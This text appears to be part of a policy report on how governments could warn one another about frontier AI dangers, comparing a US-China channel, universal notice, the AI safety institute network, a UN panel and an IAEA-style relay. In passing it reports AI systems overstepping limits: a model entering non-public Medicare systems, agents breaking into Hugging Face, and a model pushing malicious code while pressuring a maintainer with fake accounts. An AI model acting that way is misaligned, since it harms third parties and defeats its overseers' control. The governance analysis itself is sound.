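The main objection is that the United States and China would receive warnings about risks to people everywhere. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have guaranteed Australia a warning, because neither government would have been obliged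 to pass one on.

A more dangerous case would be a model that finds a flaw in software used worldwide. The United States and China could warn each other and repair their own systems while other countries remained exposed without knowing it. Other countries would also have no say in setting the threshold for an alert. If an alert requires a threat to American or Chinese national security, an attack that shuts down hospitals in Kenya might not qualify.

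Supporters of a small channel can reply that it is available now, while a wider agreement could take years. The United States and China went from a public proposal to an agreement in principle in less than a week. The article republished by the Geneva centre argues that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical steps. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested to the Associated Press that other countries might follow the American and Chinese precedent.

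The history of nuclear notification only partly supports this reply. The US-Soviet hotline never became a general warning system, and states negotiated a separate convention on nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. Notification of missile launches did spread more widely, through the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which more than 140 states have joined. But the code came 14 years after the US-Soviet agreement on launches, and China has not joined.

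Other countries could benefit before becoming members. The published terms do not make the channel exclusive, and the United States could have called Australia and China on the same day. The two governments could commit now to passing each alert to any country whose systems it names, and to letting the other do the same. But an alert about a flaw in software used almost everywhere would name no particular country, so the two governments would still have to decide how to warn the rest of the world.

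## Notify every state

A flaw in software that almost every country uses puts nearly all of them at risk, and the simplest response is to tell them all. Under universal notification, the state of origin would send the same notice to every government, probably through a central register, or clearing-house. That state would not have to predict which countries will be harmed or decide which governments it trusts.

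### Why every government might have a claim

The argument for notifying every state is that frontier AI could endanger people in all of them. A pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model would spread beyond the country whose company built the model, and an AI agent that copied itself between servers could end up anywhere. Almost nobody outside the state of origin has agreed to these risks, and a voter in Bolivia, for example, cannot remove the officials who supervise an American or Chinese company.

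The case for warning affected states therefore extends to every government. Bolivians are not made safer by living far from the data centre or by their country's lack of bargaining power, so neither is a reason to tell their government later than others. A poor country may have a stronger claim to be told, because it has fewer ways to find out for itself.

This reasoning applies only to dangers that are worldwide or whose victims nobody can identify in time, so it does not cover a model that can break the security of one country's identity cards.

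Consent is also an awkward basis for the argument. If the risk is unfair because Bolivia has not agreed to it, notifying Bolivia does not make it fair. Supporters can concede this and say that a government needs time to prepare even more when it cannot refuse a risk. But then the case for telling Bolivia depends on whether it could do something useful with the notice, and on whether telling every government would create new dangers.

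### Duties that states owe to everyone

Under international law, each state owes some duties to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"), and the ban on genocide is a standard example. Any state may demand that a breach stop and not happen again, even if the breach has not harmed it, but an unharmed state cannot claim compensation for itself. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice put the duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions in this category, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas.

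In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at the University of Toronto, broadly interprets the opinion to mean that states owe all their duties to prevent environmental harm to everyone, including procedural duties such as assessment and notification. Brunnée adds that a state can breach the duty of prevention even if no harm follows. If the same rule applied to AI, a government that didn't disclose a dangerous model could be in breach even if the model caused no harm.

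A duty owed to all states is different from a duty to notify all states. Suppose the United States must warn Kenya about a danger and fails to. If it owed that duty to all states, Brazil could complain about the failure but would not gain a right to be warned itself. In *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, Brunnée and Schrijver (2023) asked whether a state would have to notify every other state of risks to areas that belong to no state. They found little state practice and treated the question as open.

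They were writing for the Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International), a private association of international lawyers. The Institute answered two years later in its resolution *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). Under article 6, a state that learns of a risk from an activity under its jurisdiction or control must take timely measures "to notify all other States of that risk". It must also provide relevant information, consult in good faith and make the information public as far as possible. The article applies to both planned and existing activities, and states may send notices through international organisations.

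The wording would suit AI well, but the resolution covers only the natural environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Brunnée and Schrijver noted that some scholars count the internet and software code among the world's commons, but the Institute limited the resolution to physical areas. The resolution is also not binding, and part of its declared purpose is to develop the law rather than record it.

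Their interim report also excluded harm inside a state's territory, even if it comes through the commons, as when greenhouse gases raise the sea and flood a coast. They classed that as ordinary cross-border harm. By the same logic, an AI attack on hospitals in 190 countries would be 190 cases of ordinary cross-border harm, each governed by the rules on notifying affected states. A duty to notify every state about AI will therefore need a new agreement, for which article 6 can serve as a draft.

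### The right to life and precaution

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that existing law obliges states to regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of human extinction. The argument relies partly on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be serious or irreversible. Experts disagree about whether AI could end humanity, and the principle was made for such uncertain risks.

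The other half of their case is the right to life, which requires governments to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. A threat need not be imminent. In a complaint against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered the effects of sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has added that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant harm to people abroad.

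Druzin and colleagues derive from these rulings a continuing duty to assess the risks of AI and to have laws on licensing, operating and supervising it. They acknowledge that some of the premises are disputed. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and some scholars apply the principle only to the environment.

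Druzin and colleagues do not claim that states must notify one another, and they leave the form of regulation open. They come closest when they discuss cooperation. In the MOX Plant case of 2001, which concerned a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 (2019), its guide to the right to life, comes closer to notification. It lists notifying "other States concerned" about natural disasters and emergencies among the measures for protecting people from environmental dangers. China has never ratified the treaty that the comment interprets, although Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life also binds every state as customary law.

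Both authorities favour telling the states that face a danger. They support notifying every state only if every state is "concerned" when the danger is human extinction. That is a fair inference if a developer's tests show that a particular model could escape control and spread worldwide. It is a weak basis for a general rule, because nobody can entirely rule out catastrophe from nearly any frontier model. A duty based on uncertainty alone would require notice of nearly all of them, so states would first have to agree on a threshold. A duty to notify every state is therefore compatible with Druzin and colleagues' argument but does not follow from it.

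### How universal notice works elsewhere

States already send notices about space activities, missile launches and ocean projects to large groups of governments. The main arrangements differ in who passes the notice on and how much the sender must disclose.

| Arrangement | Sender | Relay | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, article XI (1967) | State conducting the activity | UN Secretary-General | Nature, conduct, locations and results of the activity | No deadline |
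| Registration Convention (in force 1976) | State that registers the object | UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which publishes the notice | Launch date, orbit and general function | After launch, "as soon as practicable" |
| Hague Code of Conduct (2002) | State planning a launch | Austria, which passes the notice to the other participating states | Class of missile or rocket, launch window, launch area and direction | Before launch |
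| High seas agreement (2023) | State with jurisdiction or control over the activity | Clearing-house run by the agreement's secretariat | Notice of the plan and environmental impact assessment | Before the activity is authorised |

States have made only slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to Article XI, about one a year, according to the International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026). The treaty sets no format, and states agree to share information only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Many just issue press releases. States rarely report military missions, and when a mission has both civilian and military uses, they usually describe only the civilian ones. An AI agreement with the same wording would probably fail in the same way, and the most sensitive models would be the most likely to go unreported.

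The Registration Convention requires states to report a short, fixed list of facts, and they comply with it far better. About 85 per cent of the satellites and other spacecraft ever launched into orbit or beyond are on the register, according to the UN space office (UNOOSA) web page *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. The share is falling. It was roughly 92 per cent in 2023, when UNOOSA put the number of registered satellites at 15,550 out of almost 17,000, and about 88 per cent in July 2024.

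The register is also slow. Sundahl and Salmeri (2021), in *The Registration of Lunar Activities*, blame the loose deadline and the use of diplomatic notes to send the information. They add that nobody verifies what states submit, and that some states hold back because registration is linked to liability for damage. In February 2026, UNOOSA listed 24 submissions it was still processing. Delay matters little for a satellite that will orbit for years, but it could make a warning about an AI attack useless.

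Under the voluntary Hague Code, participating states are supposed to notify each other, but not the public, before they launch missiles. Iran and North Korea, like China, have not joined, so their neighbours receive no notice under the code of some of the tests that worry them most. Members have not always complied either. Russia suspended its notices in 2008, when the United States was not sending any under the code. Even so, the code shows that governments will agree to give many others advance notice of a sensitive military activity if they have to disclose only a few facts.

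The high seas agreement, formally the Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction, requires much more. If a planned activity may seriously pollute or damage the ocean, the responsible state must assess the effects and publish the assessment through the clearing-house. All states can comment, and the process gives particular attention to nearby coastal states that may be the most affected. The responsible state still makes the decision. The agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026, so it has no meaningful record of compliance yet. Notifying every state and consulting the most exposed more closely would suit AI, since even a worldwide danger does not threaten all countries equally.

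A warning about an asteroid is a closer parallel than any of these routine notices. In early 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at more than 1 per cent, and nobody could say which country it might strike. The UN Secretary-General informed all member states, in the first activation of the international planetary defence mechanism, according to a summary of the UN space office's year reposted by Gondola. Later observations ruled out an impact with the Earth. It was safe to warn every state because the warning could not help any of them create such a threat.

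### What an AI notice would give away

The space, missile and ocean notices are nearly as harmless. A launch window does not help anyone build a rocket, and an assessment of a seabed project mostly describes its effects on one part of the ocean. An AI notice could be much more useful to an imitator. If it gave the planned computing power, rivals would learn how much the developer thought it needed. If it announced a new ability, they would learn that the ability was within reach and worth pursuing. If it named the software a model could break, even attackers without the model would learn where to look. The chance of a leak also grows with every government that receives the notice.

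Compliance would also be harder to measure. UNOOSA calculates the share of satellites that states have reported, but nobody could do the same for training runs because they are easier to hide than launches.

The obvious reply is to leave out the technical detail. In the invented case, State A and State B could tell every government that on 1 March a company will release a model that finds software flaws better than human experts. They could advise hospitals, banks and power companies to install all outstanding updates by then, and give the address of an office that will answer questions. The notice would omit the computing power, the training methods, the test results and any flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. A state that is particularly exposed could ask for more detail in confidence.

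Sundahl and Salmeri recommend something similar for activities on the Moon. States would send a notice when they license an activity, so that others can adjust their plans. They would name a point of contact, explain how to request consultations, and attach a safety assessment with measures to reduce the risk. The idea also applies to AI, but states would have to leave the full safety assessment out of the universal notice if it described how to misuse the model.

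Even a short notice reveals that a model is coming and roughly what it can do. How much this harms the developer depends on the timing. Notice two weeks before release gives rivals two weeks' warning, while notice before training might give them most of a year. Notifying every state is therefore much easier to justify before release than before training, although it would then come too late to warn states of any danger that arose during testing, as it did in the Hugging Face case.

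Imitators have less to gain from a notice sent after an incident, because the incident has already revealed what the model can do. But attackers may gain more, since a detailed description of an unfixed flaw could spread the attack. The first notice should therefore recommend a protective step, such as disconnecting a certain type of controller from the internet, and leave the explanation until a fix is available. Even the recommendation will indicate which product is vulnerable, so the sender has to weigh how much it helps defenders against how much it helps attackers.

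Speed matters most after an incident, and a government may need days to check what a company has told it. The International Institute of Space Law suggests that companies could submit information on their space activities directly, with a label marking any entries that a state has not confirmed. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could alert every government within hours, and its own government could confirm or correct the alert later. The clearing-house would need to check the sender's identity, since a forged warning could lead hospitals around the world to shut down working systems.

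Short notices risk becoming empty. If every frontier release came with the same vague sentence about cyber risk, officials would soon stop reading the notices. A reasonable threshold would be to notify all states only when asking them to do something they would not otherwise do.

### What a government without AI experts could do

Many governments would have no one able to judge whether a developer's account of its model was accurate. They could still act on a warning that came with clear advice. Before the release of a model that finds software flaws, a health ministry could:

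- tell hospitals to install updates and make backup copies of patient records that are not connected to the network;
- take old equipment that can no longer be updated off the internet;
- check that wards can work on paper for a few days;
- keep technical staff on call during the week of the release.

Officials can do all of this without knowing how the model works. Most of it is good practice anyway, but a date gives them a reason to do it now and helps them justify the spending.

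A warning about biological misuse would be harder to act on. A government could ask laboratories and clinics to report unusual infections quickly, and check its supplies of protective equipment, but it could not prepare a vaccine if the notice did not identify the pathogen. If an agent had escaped its developer's control, the most useful information would be which network addresses it was using and whom to call. A government could pass the addresses to its internet providers and hosting companies, which could block or disconnect the agent without understanding the model behind it.

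The notice would help least in countries that lacked the means to follow its advice. A hospital that depends on one old computer cannot unplug it, and a ministry with two network engineers cannot update every clinic in two weeks. Such countries could pool staff with their neighbours or ask the state of origin for help. They would also need someone with access to the test results to answer questions that a short notice left open, such as whether a particular model of hospital scanner was at risk.

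## Notify the network of AI safety institutes

People who test AI models for a living are best able to say whether a hospital scanner is at risk, and many of them work at AI safety institutes. Ten institutes and equivalent bodies belong to a network that has officially been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) since December 2025. If notices went to the Network, specialists would read them first and could advise their own governments on what to do.

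### How the Network developed

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. It set out their ambition to build a network for the science of AI safety. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a US think tank, Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become members, and Kenya filled the last place.

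The list has not changed since. China is not on it, although it attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 (Silicon UK, *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*). India and all Latin American countries are also absent.

The United States first chaired the Network. When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they adopted the present name and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the name change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The Network's stated purpose is to build shared scientific understanding and internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. It has no known secretariat of its own.

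The members' joint work has mostly been about test methods. At the San Francisco meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced findings from a first joint exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two further exercises in 2025 covered safeguards in ten languages and the behaviour of AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. In the agent tests, too, the institutes were more interested in how to run the tests than in ranking the models.

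The Network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the document explains how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. Shared methods matter for notification because a notice that a model completes 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how the testers scored partial success. If the institutes in London and Tokyo test in the same way, the Tokyo institute can understand a result from London without repeating the work.

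The exercises provide much less evidence about whether the members can share secrets. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, so the members could test it together without a company having to trust ten governments with an unreleased model.

### What the founding texts allow

The Seoul statement comes closest to providing a basis for notification. Its list of possible joint steps includes sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. A UK government press release from the same day said that the work "will include" these steps, but the statement says only that it "may". The statement does not specify who would send information or by when, and it has no rules on confidentiality.

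Incident monitoring had already become a lower priority by the time the Network began work. *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) by ANSI, the American standards body, lists synthetic content, testing of foundation models, and risk assessment as the three areas of focus at the launch. The Network had never built an incident service, so the change of name in 2025 did not remove one.

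The members could still accept confidential notices, but they would need a new agreement among themselves and probably changes to domestic rules on what information each institute may share abroad.

Governments recently passed up a chance to give the Network this job. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. The signatories recognised that the Network could help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. In a separate passage, which does not mention the Network, they supported sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents and agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Only four of the nine governments (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) are members of the Network in their own right,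 and the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

### Why specialists might be the best recipients

AI safety institutes employ people who can interpret a technical notice, whereas a foreign ministry would have to find someone who could. Several institutes already work with the developers who would send the notices, so their staff could ask the company's testers what a result meant. Institute staff also check such claims routinely, which would make it harder for a developer to play down a danger.

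The Network could start quickly, whereas a treaty-based agency would take much longer. The Network first met six months after its statement of intent, and it changed its name and leadership at an ordinary meeting.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues more broadly for this kind of arrangement. No single institution runs the internet. Separate organisations set technical standards and manage addresses, and common protocols connect their work. Komaitis wants AI expertise to grow in the same way, from the bottom up, because governments otherwise depend on the companies they regulate for the evidence needed to regulate them. On this view, notifying ten institutes is safer than notifying one office, because each institute can question the notice, while a single office's mistakes would be passed on to everyone.

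*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests that the Network should choose work that is urgent, suits the institutes' skills and benefits from collaboration. Notification is urgent and benefits from collaboration. Whether it suits the institutes' skills depends on the task. They are well qualified to judge a model's test results, but passing on an alert in the middle of the night requires different skills.

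### Relay through a home institute

In the simplest design, a developer sends its notice to the institute in its home country. The institute checks the notice, asks the developer about anything unclear, removes details that would help an attacker and forwards the rest to the other members. Each member then decides which ministries, hospitals or network operators in its own country need to act.

A relay puts little burden on the company, which deals with one government that it already knows. But the other nine members see only what the home government chooses to share. In the United States, the notice might not go to the institute first, because the White House task force is setting up its own reporting channel. The institute might then have to wait for another office to pass on a report before it could relay anything.

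The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, so one member had OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. There is no public record that the Office told the other members, and the AI Act's requirement of a confidentiality agreement would have applied to them too. Members would have to sign such agreements before an incident for a relay to be useful during one.

The institutes could circulate reports from victims the same way. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had given the agent's network addresses to the French or American institute, and that institute had circulated them, every member could have asked the developers in its country to search their logs. OpenAI might then have made the discovery sooner.

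On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed something similar, a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). It would cover problems that governments, businesses and other users encounter, since developers may never hear of them. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what to record, and then look for secure ways to exchange the reports. Small groups of willing countries could start without the rest. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong made the proposal, promised talks among experts but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Singapore belongs to the Network and could offer to run a trial there.

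A relay also needs a rule for countries that host the computers. In the invented case, the company would tell State A's institute, which would tell the other members. If State B is not a member, it would hear nothing about a model in a data centre on its territory. The home institute should therefore have to inform the host state even if it is not a member.

### One notice to every member

The developer could instead send one notice to all ten members. The members would first have to agree on who in each institute may open it, which ministries may see it, whether intelligence agencies may use it and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. All members would receive the same text at the same time, and no home government could delay or edit it. The institutes could also divide the testing, with one running hacking tests while another checked whether the model's safeguards held in other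 languages.

The company would be taking a bigger risk, because a leak from any of the ten members would expose it, so it would probably write less. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute argues that test reports should be open about the purpose and method of a test, but should withhold material such as data on biological or cyber hazards and details of how testers got round a model's safeguards. The same division would work for a notice to all members, which could state what the model can do and how the developer found out, but leave out the test questions and the attacks that succeeded.

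An incident in Britain is a good argument against relying on one institute. In July 2026, AISI was testing an Anthropic model with internet access when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI published an investigation in October and said no harm had resulted. Under a relay, AISI might have had to decide how much to tell the other members about its own mistake.

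A relay is the better choice before release, when the contents of a notice are most sensitive and there is usually time for a home institute to check and edit it. After an incident, a delay of hours matters and some of the facts are already public, so a short alert should go to every member at the same time, with the technical evidence following through the home institute.

### The Venice proposal

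Some prominent scientists had asked for a stronger body before the Network first met. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China and the West, held their third meeting in Venice in September 2024. According to Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, participants included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

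The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued by a group of scientists, asked each state to set up an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. An international body would bring these authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires" (warning levels that trigger further action). Experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Later, the body could set standards and verify that states enforced them, and countries might make access to their markets depend on compliance.

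Registering a model before training or release would be a form of prior notification. The scientists did not specify whether a developer would register only with its own government or the international body would also see the entry. But they expected that states might one day verify each other's "declarations of significant training runs", so they evidently envisaged governments giving each other some notice.

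Very little of what the scientists proposed in Venice exists. The Network first met two months later, but governments had been planning it since May, so the scientists deserve little credit for it. The Network has no Chinese member, keeps no register of models and has no tripwires.

Political leaders have since moved towards the Venice ideas, at least on paper, but two years after Venice governments are still discussing whether to build the body that the scientists wanted as a first step. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which is close to a tripwire. Five Network members were represented among the original signatories (Australia, Canada, the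 European Commission, Kenya and Singapore), but the United States and China were not. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a multilateral framework within a year.

### Governments behind the institutes

An institute is part of a government and follows its policy. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. This is legitimate, and diplomats would do the same in any other channel, but the scientific setting could lead foreign recipients to expect an independence that the institutes do not have. In a trade dispute, a government could order its institute to stop forwarding notices, and the other members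 might take the silence to mean that there was nothing to report. One remedy is to require each member to report regularly whether it is withholding anything, so that a government would have to lie to conceal a notice.

The Network also cannot require anyone to send a notice, but domestic law can. Companies already have to report certain incidents under the AI Act and SB 53, and members could agree to exchange those reports where their laws permit. This arrangement would have the same gaps as those laws, including the lack of any binding federal reporting duty in the United States.

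The Network's move from safety towards measurement has had mixed effects. Better measurement makes notices easier to judge, but the Network has been meeting alongside academic conferences, in San Diego and then in Seoul, and a group on that timetable has no obvious way to handle an emergency. Each institute would need a duty officer or an arrangement with its national cybersecurity agency, which may already have staff on call. Britain's institute has moved closer to national security, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. Such ties could make emergency cover easier to arrange, but they could also make an institute more reluctant to tell foreigners what it knows. AISI says the members will next give particular attention to agents, the kind of system that caused the summer's incidents.

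### Associate members and a link to China

The hardest objection to answer is that the network includes only some states. Hospitals in Bolivia may run the same software as hospitals in Japan, but only Japan would get the notice. Admitting every state as a full member would solve this, but the network would lose the confidentiality that makes companies willing to report.

Associate membership is a reasonable compromise. An associate would name a contact point, which could be its cybersecurity centre if it has no AI institute, and accept the Network's confidentiality rules. It would receive short warnings with advice on how to respond, and could put questions to a full member that had seen the evidence. Only full members would see test results. Sierra Leone and Bahrain, which signed the Paris declaration, would be natural candidates. The rules should require full members to send protective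 advice to associates at the same time as they send it to each other, so that associates are not always told late.

China needs a different arrangement. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials see test results for unreleased American models, and China would presumably feel the same about its own. A separate link with China could cover only incidents. If a Chinese model were attacking Australian hospitals, Australia's institute could send China the network addresses involved and ask for help in shutting the model down. China could do the same if a model from a Network country were attacking Chinese hospitals. China's contact point could be the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of Chinese research institutions that represents the country in discussions with foreign institutes, though it would need a quick way to reach officials who can give companies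 orders.

This link would still be needed alongside the planned channel between Washington and Beijing, because Australia and the other members would have no right to use that channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency. The other nine members need the same habit with China. They could begin by comparing incident categories with Chinese specialists, since neither side would have to reveal anything about an unreleased model.

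## Notify a United Nations panel or a new international agency

The United Nations includes China, Bolivia and every other government that the Network leaves out. Since 2026 it has had an AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but the Panel studies AI and does not handle emergencies. A government that wanted to warn the whole world through an international body would need a different kind of organisation, and the usual model is the IAEA.

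### What the UN panel does

The UN General Assembly established the Panel through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the Panel's first brief (Shang, 2026). They held their first meeting on 3 March. The membership list in the Panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) includes two scientists from the United States, two from China and one each from Russia and Iran. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

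The resolution asks the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Panel must produce one summary report a year and can add briefs on particular subjects. The reports should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, and they cannot cover military AI. The Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

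In September the Panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the Hugging Face break-in. It drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. The brief warns that an AI failure in one country can affect others, and that new patterns may go unnoticed because each company or government sees only some of the incidents. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar risks but makes no recommendations.

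The brief appeared on 21 September, two months after OpenAI told the public about the break-in. That is fast for a panel of 40 scientists from around the world, but a hospital under attack would need a warning within hours.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticize the brief for treating the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, meaning that the model pursued goals its developers did not intend. They see a failure of corporate oversight, and they also find the Panel opaque. The first complaint is somewhat overstated, since the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the dispute shows how much a body depends on the evidence it receives. The Panel could not settle which explanation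 was right because it had no power to demand OpenAI's records.

### Whether the Panel could take notices

The resolution neither lists receiving notices among the Panel's tasks nor forbids it, and the Panel may consult outside experts informally, so a company could probably send it a message about an incident. According to Shang, the brief calls monitoring the evidence on such incidents an important part of the Panel's work. But the Panel would have no duty to acknowledge the message or pass it on. It relies on the UN's existing resources and on donations, and the resolution does not provide for on-call staff.

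The ban on military subjects would also be a problem. A government that receives news of an attack may not know whether a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a foreign army is behind it. If the evidence began to suggest that an army was responsible, the Panel would have to drop the case, even though it had become more dangerous.

The UN General Assembly can review the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and could change the Panel's mandate. In its July report, the Panel planned further briefs and said it was ready to take on new tasks from member states. Governments have also begun to raise incident reporting at the UN. Costa Rica asked for "interoperable incident reporting" before the 2027 session of the Global Dialogue, the annual UN meeting on AI governance, according to a UN transcript. Common formats would help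 whichever body received the reports.

Giving the job to the Panel would still be a mistake, because a good scientific assessment and a good warning need opposite qualities. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains why assessments take so long. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, typically takes five to seven years to complete a full cycle, and representatives of 195 governments approve its summaries line by line. Even a faster report has to vet its sources and represent many points of view. Warnings have to go out while the facts are uncertain, so some will be false alarms. If the Panel issued them, each false alarm would weaken its authority as a scientific body, and if it waited until it was sure, its warnings would come too late.

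Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN involve governments closely, as the IPCC does, and leave an annual report on advanced AI to independent scientists elsewhere. The Assembly instead chose independent scientists for the UN body, and their findings need no UN approval. This probably helped the Panel publish its September brief quickly, but governments that did not help write a finding may feel less bound by it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy as fragile. Urgent accusations about whose model had attacked whom would severely strain that balance.

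Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, took a similar view of the UN as a whole. They thought it should build norms and consensus rather than run a technical regulator, because a few mostly American companies had the expertise and computing power. But they wanted those companies to submit their safety plans to international scrutiny. That would be less than prior notification, because a safety plan need not mention any particular model.

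The Panel would be more useful for studying past incident notices than for receiving new ones. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect confidential data from companies, then filter, combine and anonymise it for scientists. A body that received incident notices could do the same and send the Panel a set of anonymised cases every few months. The Panel could then look for patterns that no single country has enough cases to detect.

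### The IAEA as a relay

The IAEA relays warnings of nuclear accidents under a treaty that involves no inspections. This role is separate from the inspections that people usually have in mind when they call for "an IAEA for AI".

States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in response to Chernobyl, five months after the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Hugging Face likewise had to discover the July 2026 attack for itself.

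The convention covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the material may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. It applies to reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and nuclear power sources on spacecraft. It also covers the facilities and activities of companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. In the invented case, similar wording would make State A responsible for the developer and State B for the data centre.

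Article 2 requires the responsible state to notify "forthwith" both the IAEA and the states that "are or may be physically affected". It may notify those states directly or through the IAEA, and must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly send whatever information could help those states limit the consequences. The affected states therefore keep their own right to be notified, and the IAEA is an additional recipient.

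Article 3 lets states report other nuclear accidents voluntarily. It was mainly meant to cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers refused to be required to report. An AI treaty might need a similar clause for military models.

Under article 4, the Agency must immediately pass the notice on to all parties to the convention, its member states, any other state that may be affected and relevant international organisations. Kenya, for example, is not on the list of parties kept by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, but it would still get the notice because it belongs to the IAEA. Parties, member states and organisations can get the more detailed information on request.

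Article 5 lists the details, which include the facility involved, the cause, the expected course of the accident, the character of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures taken or planned. The cause can be "assumed or established", so a government does not have to finish its investigation first. It must send updates as the emergency develops, and it may supply some details in confidence.

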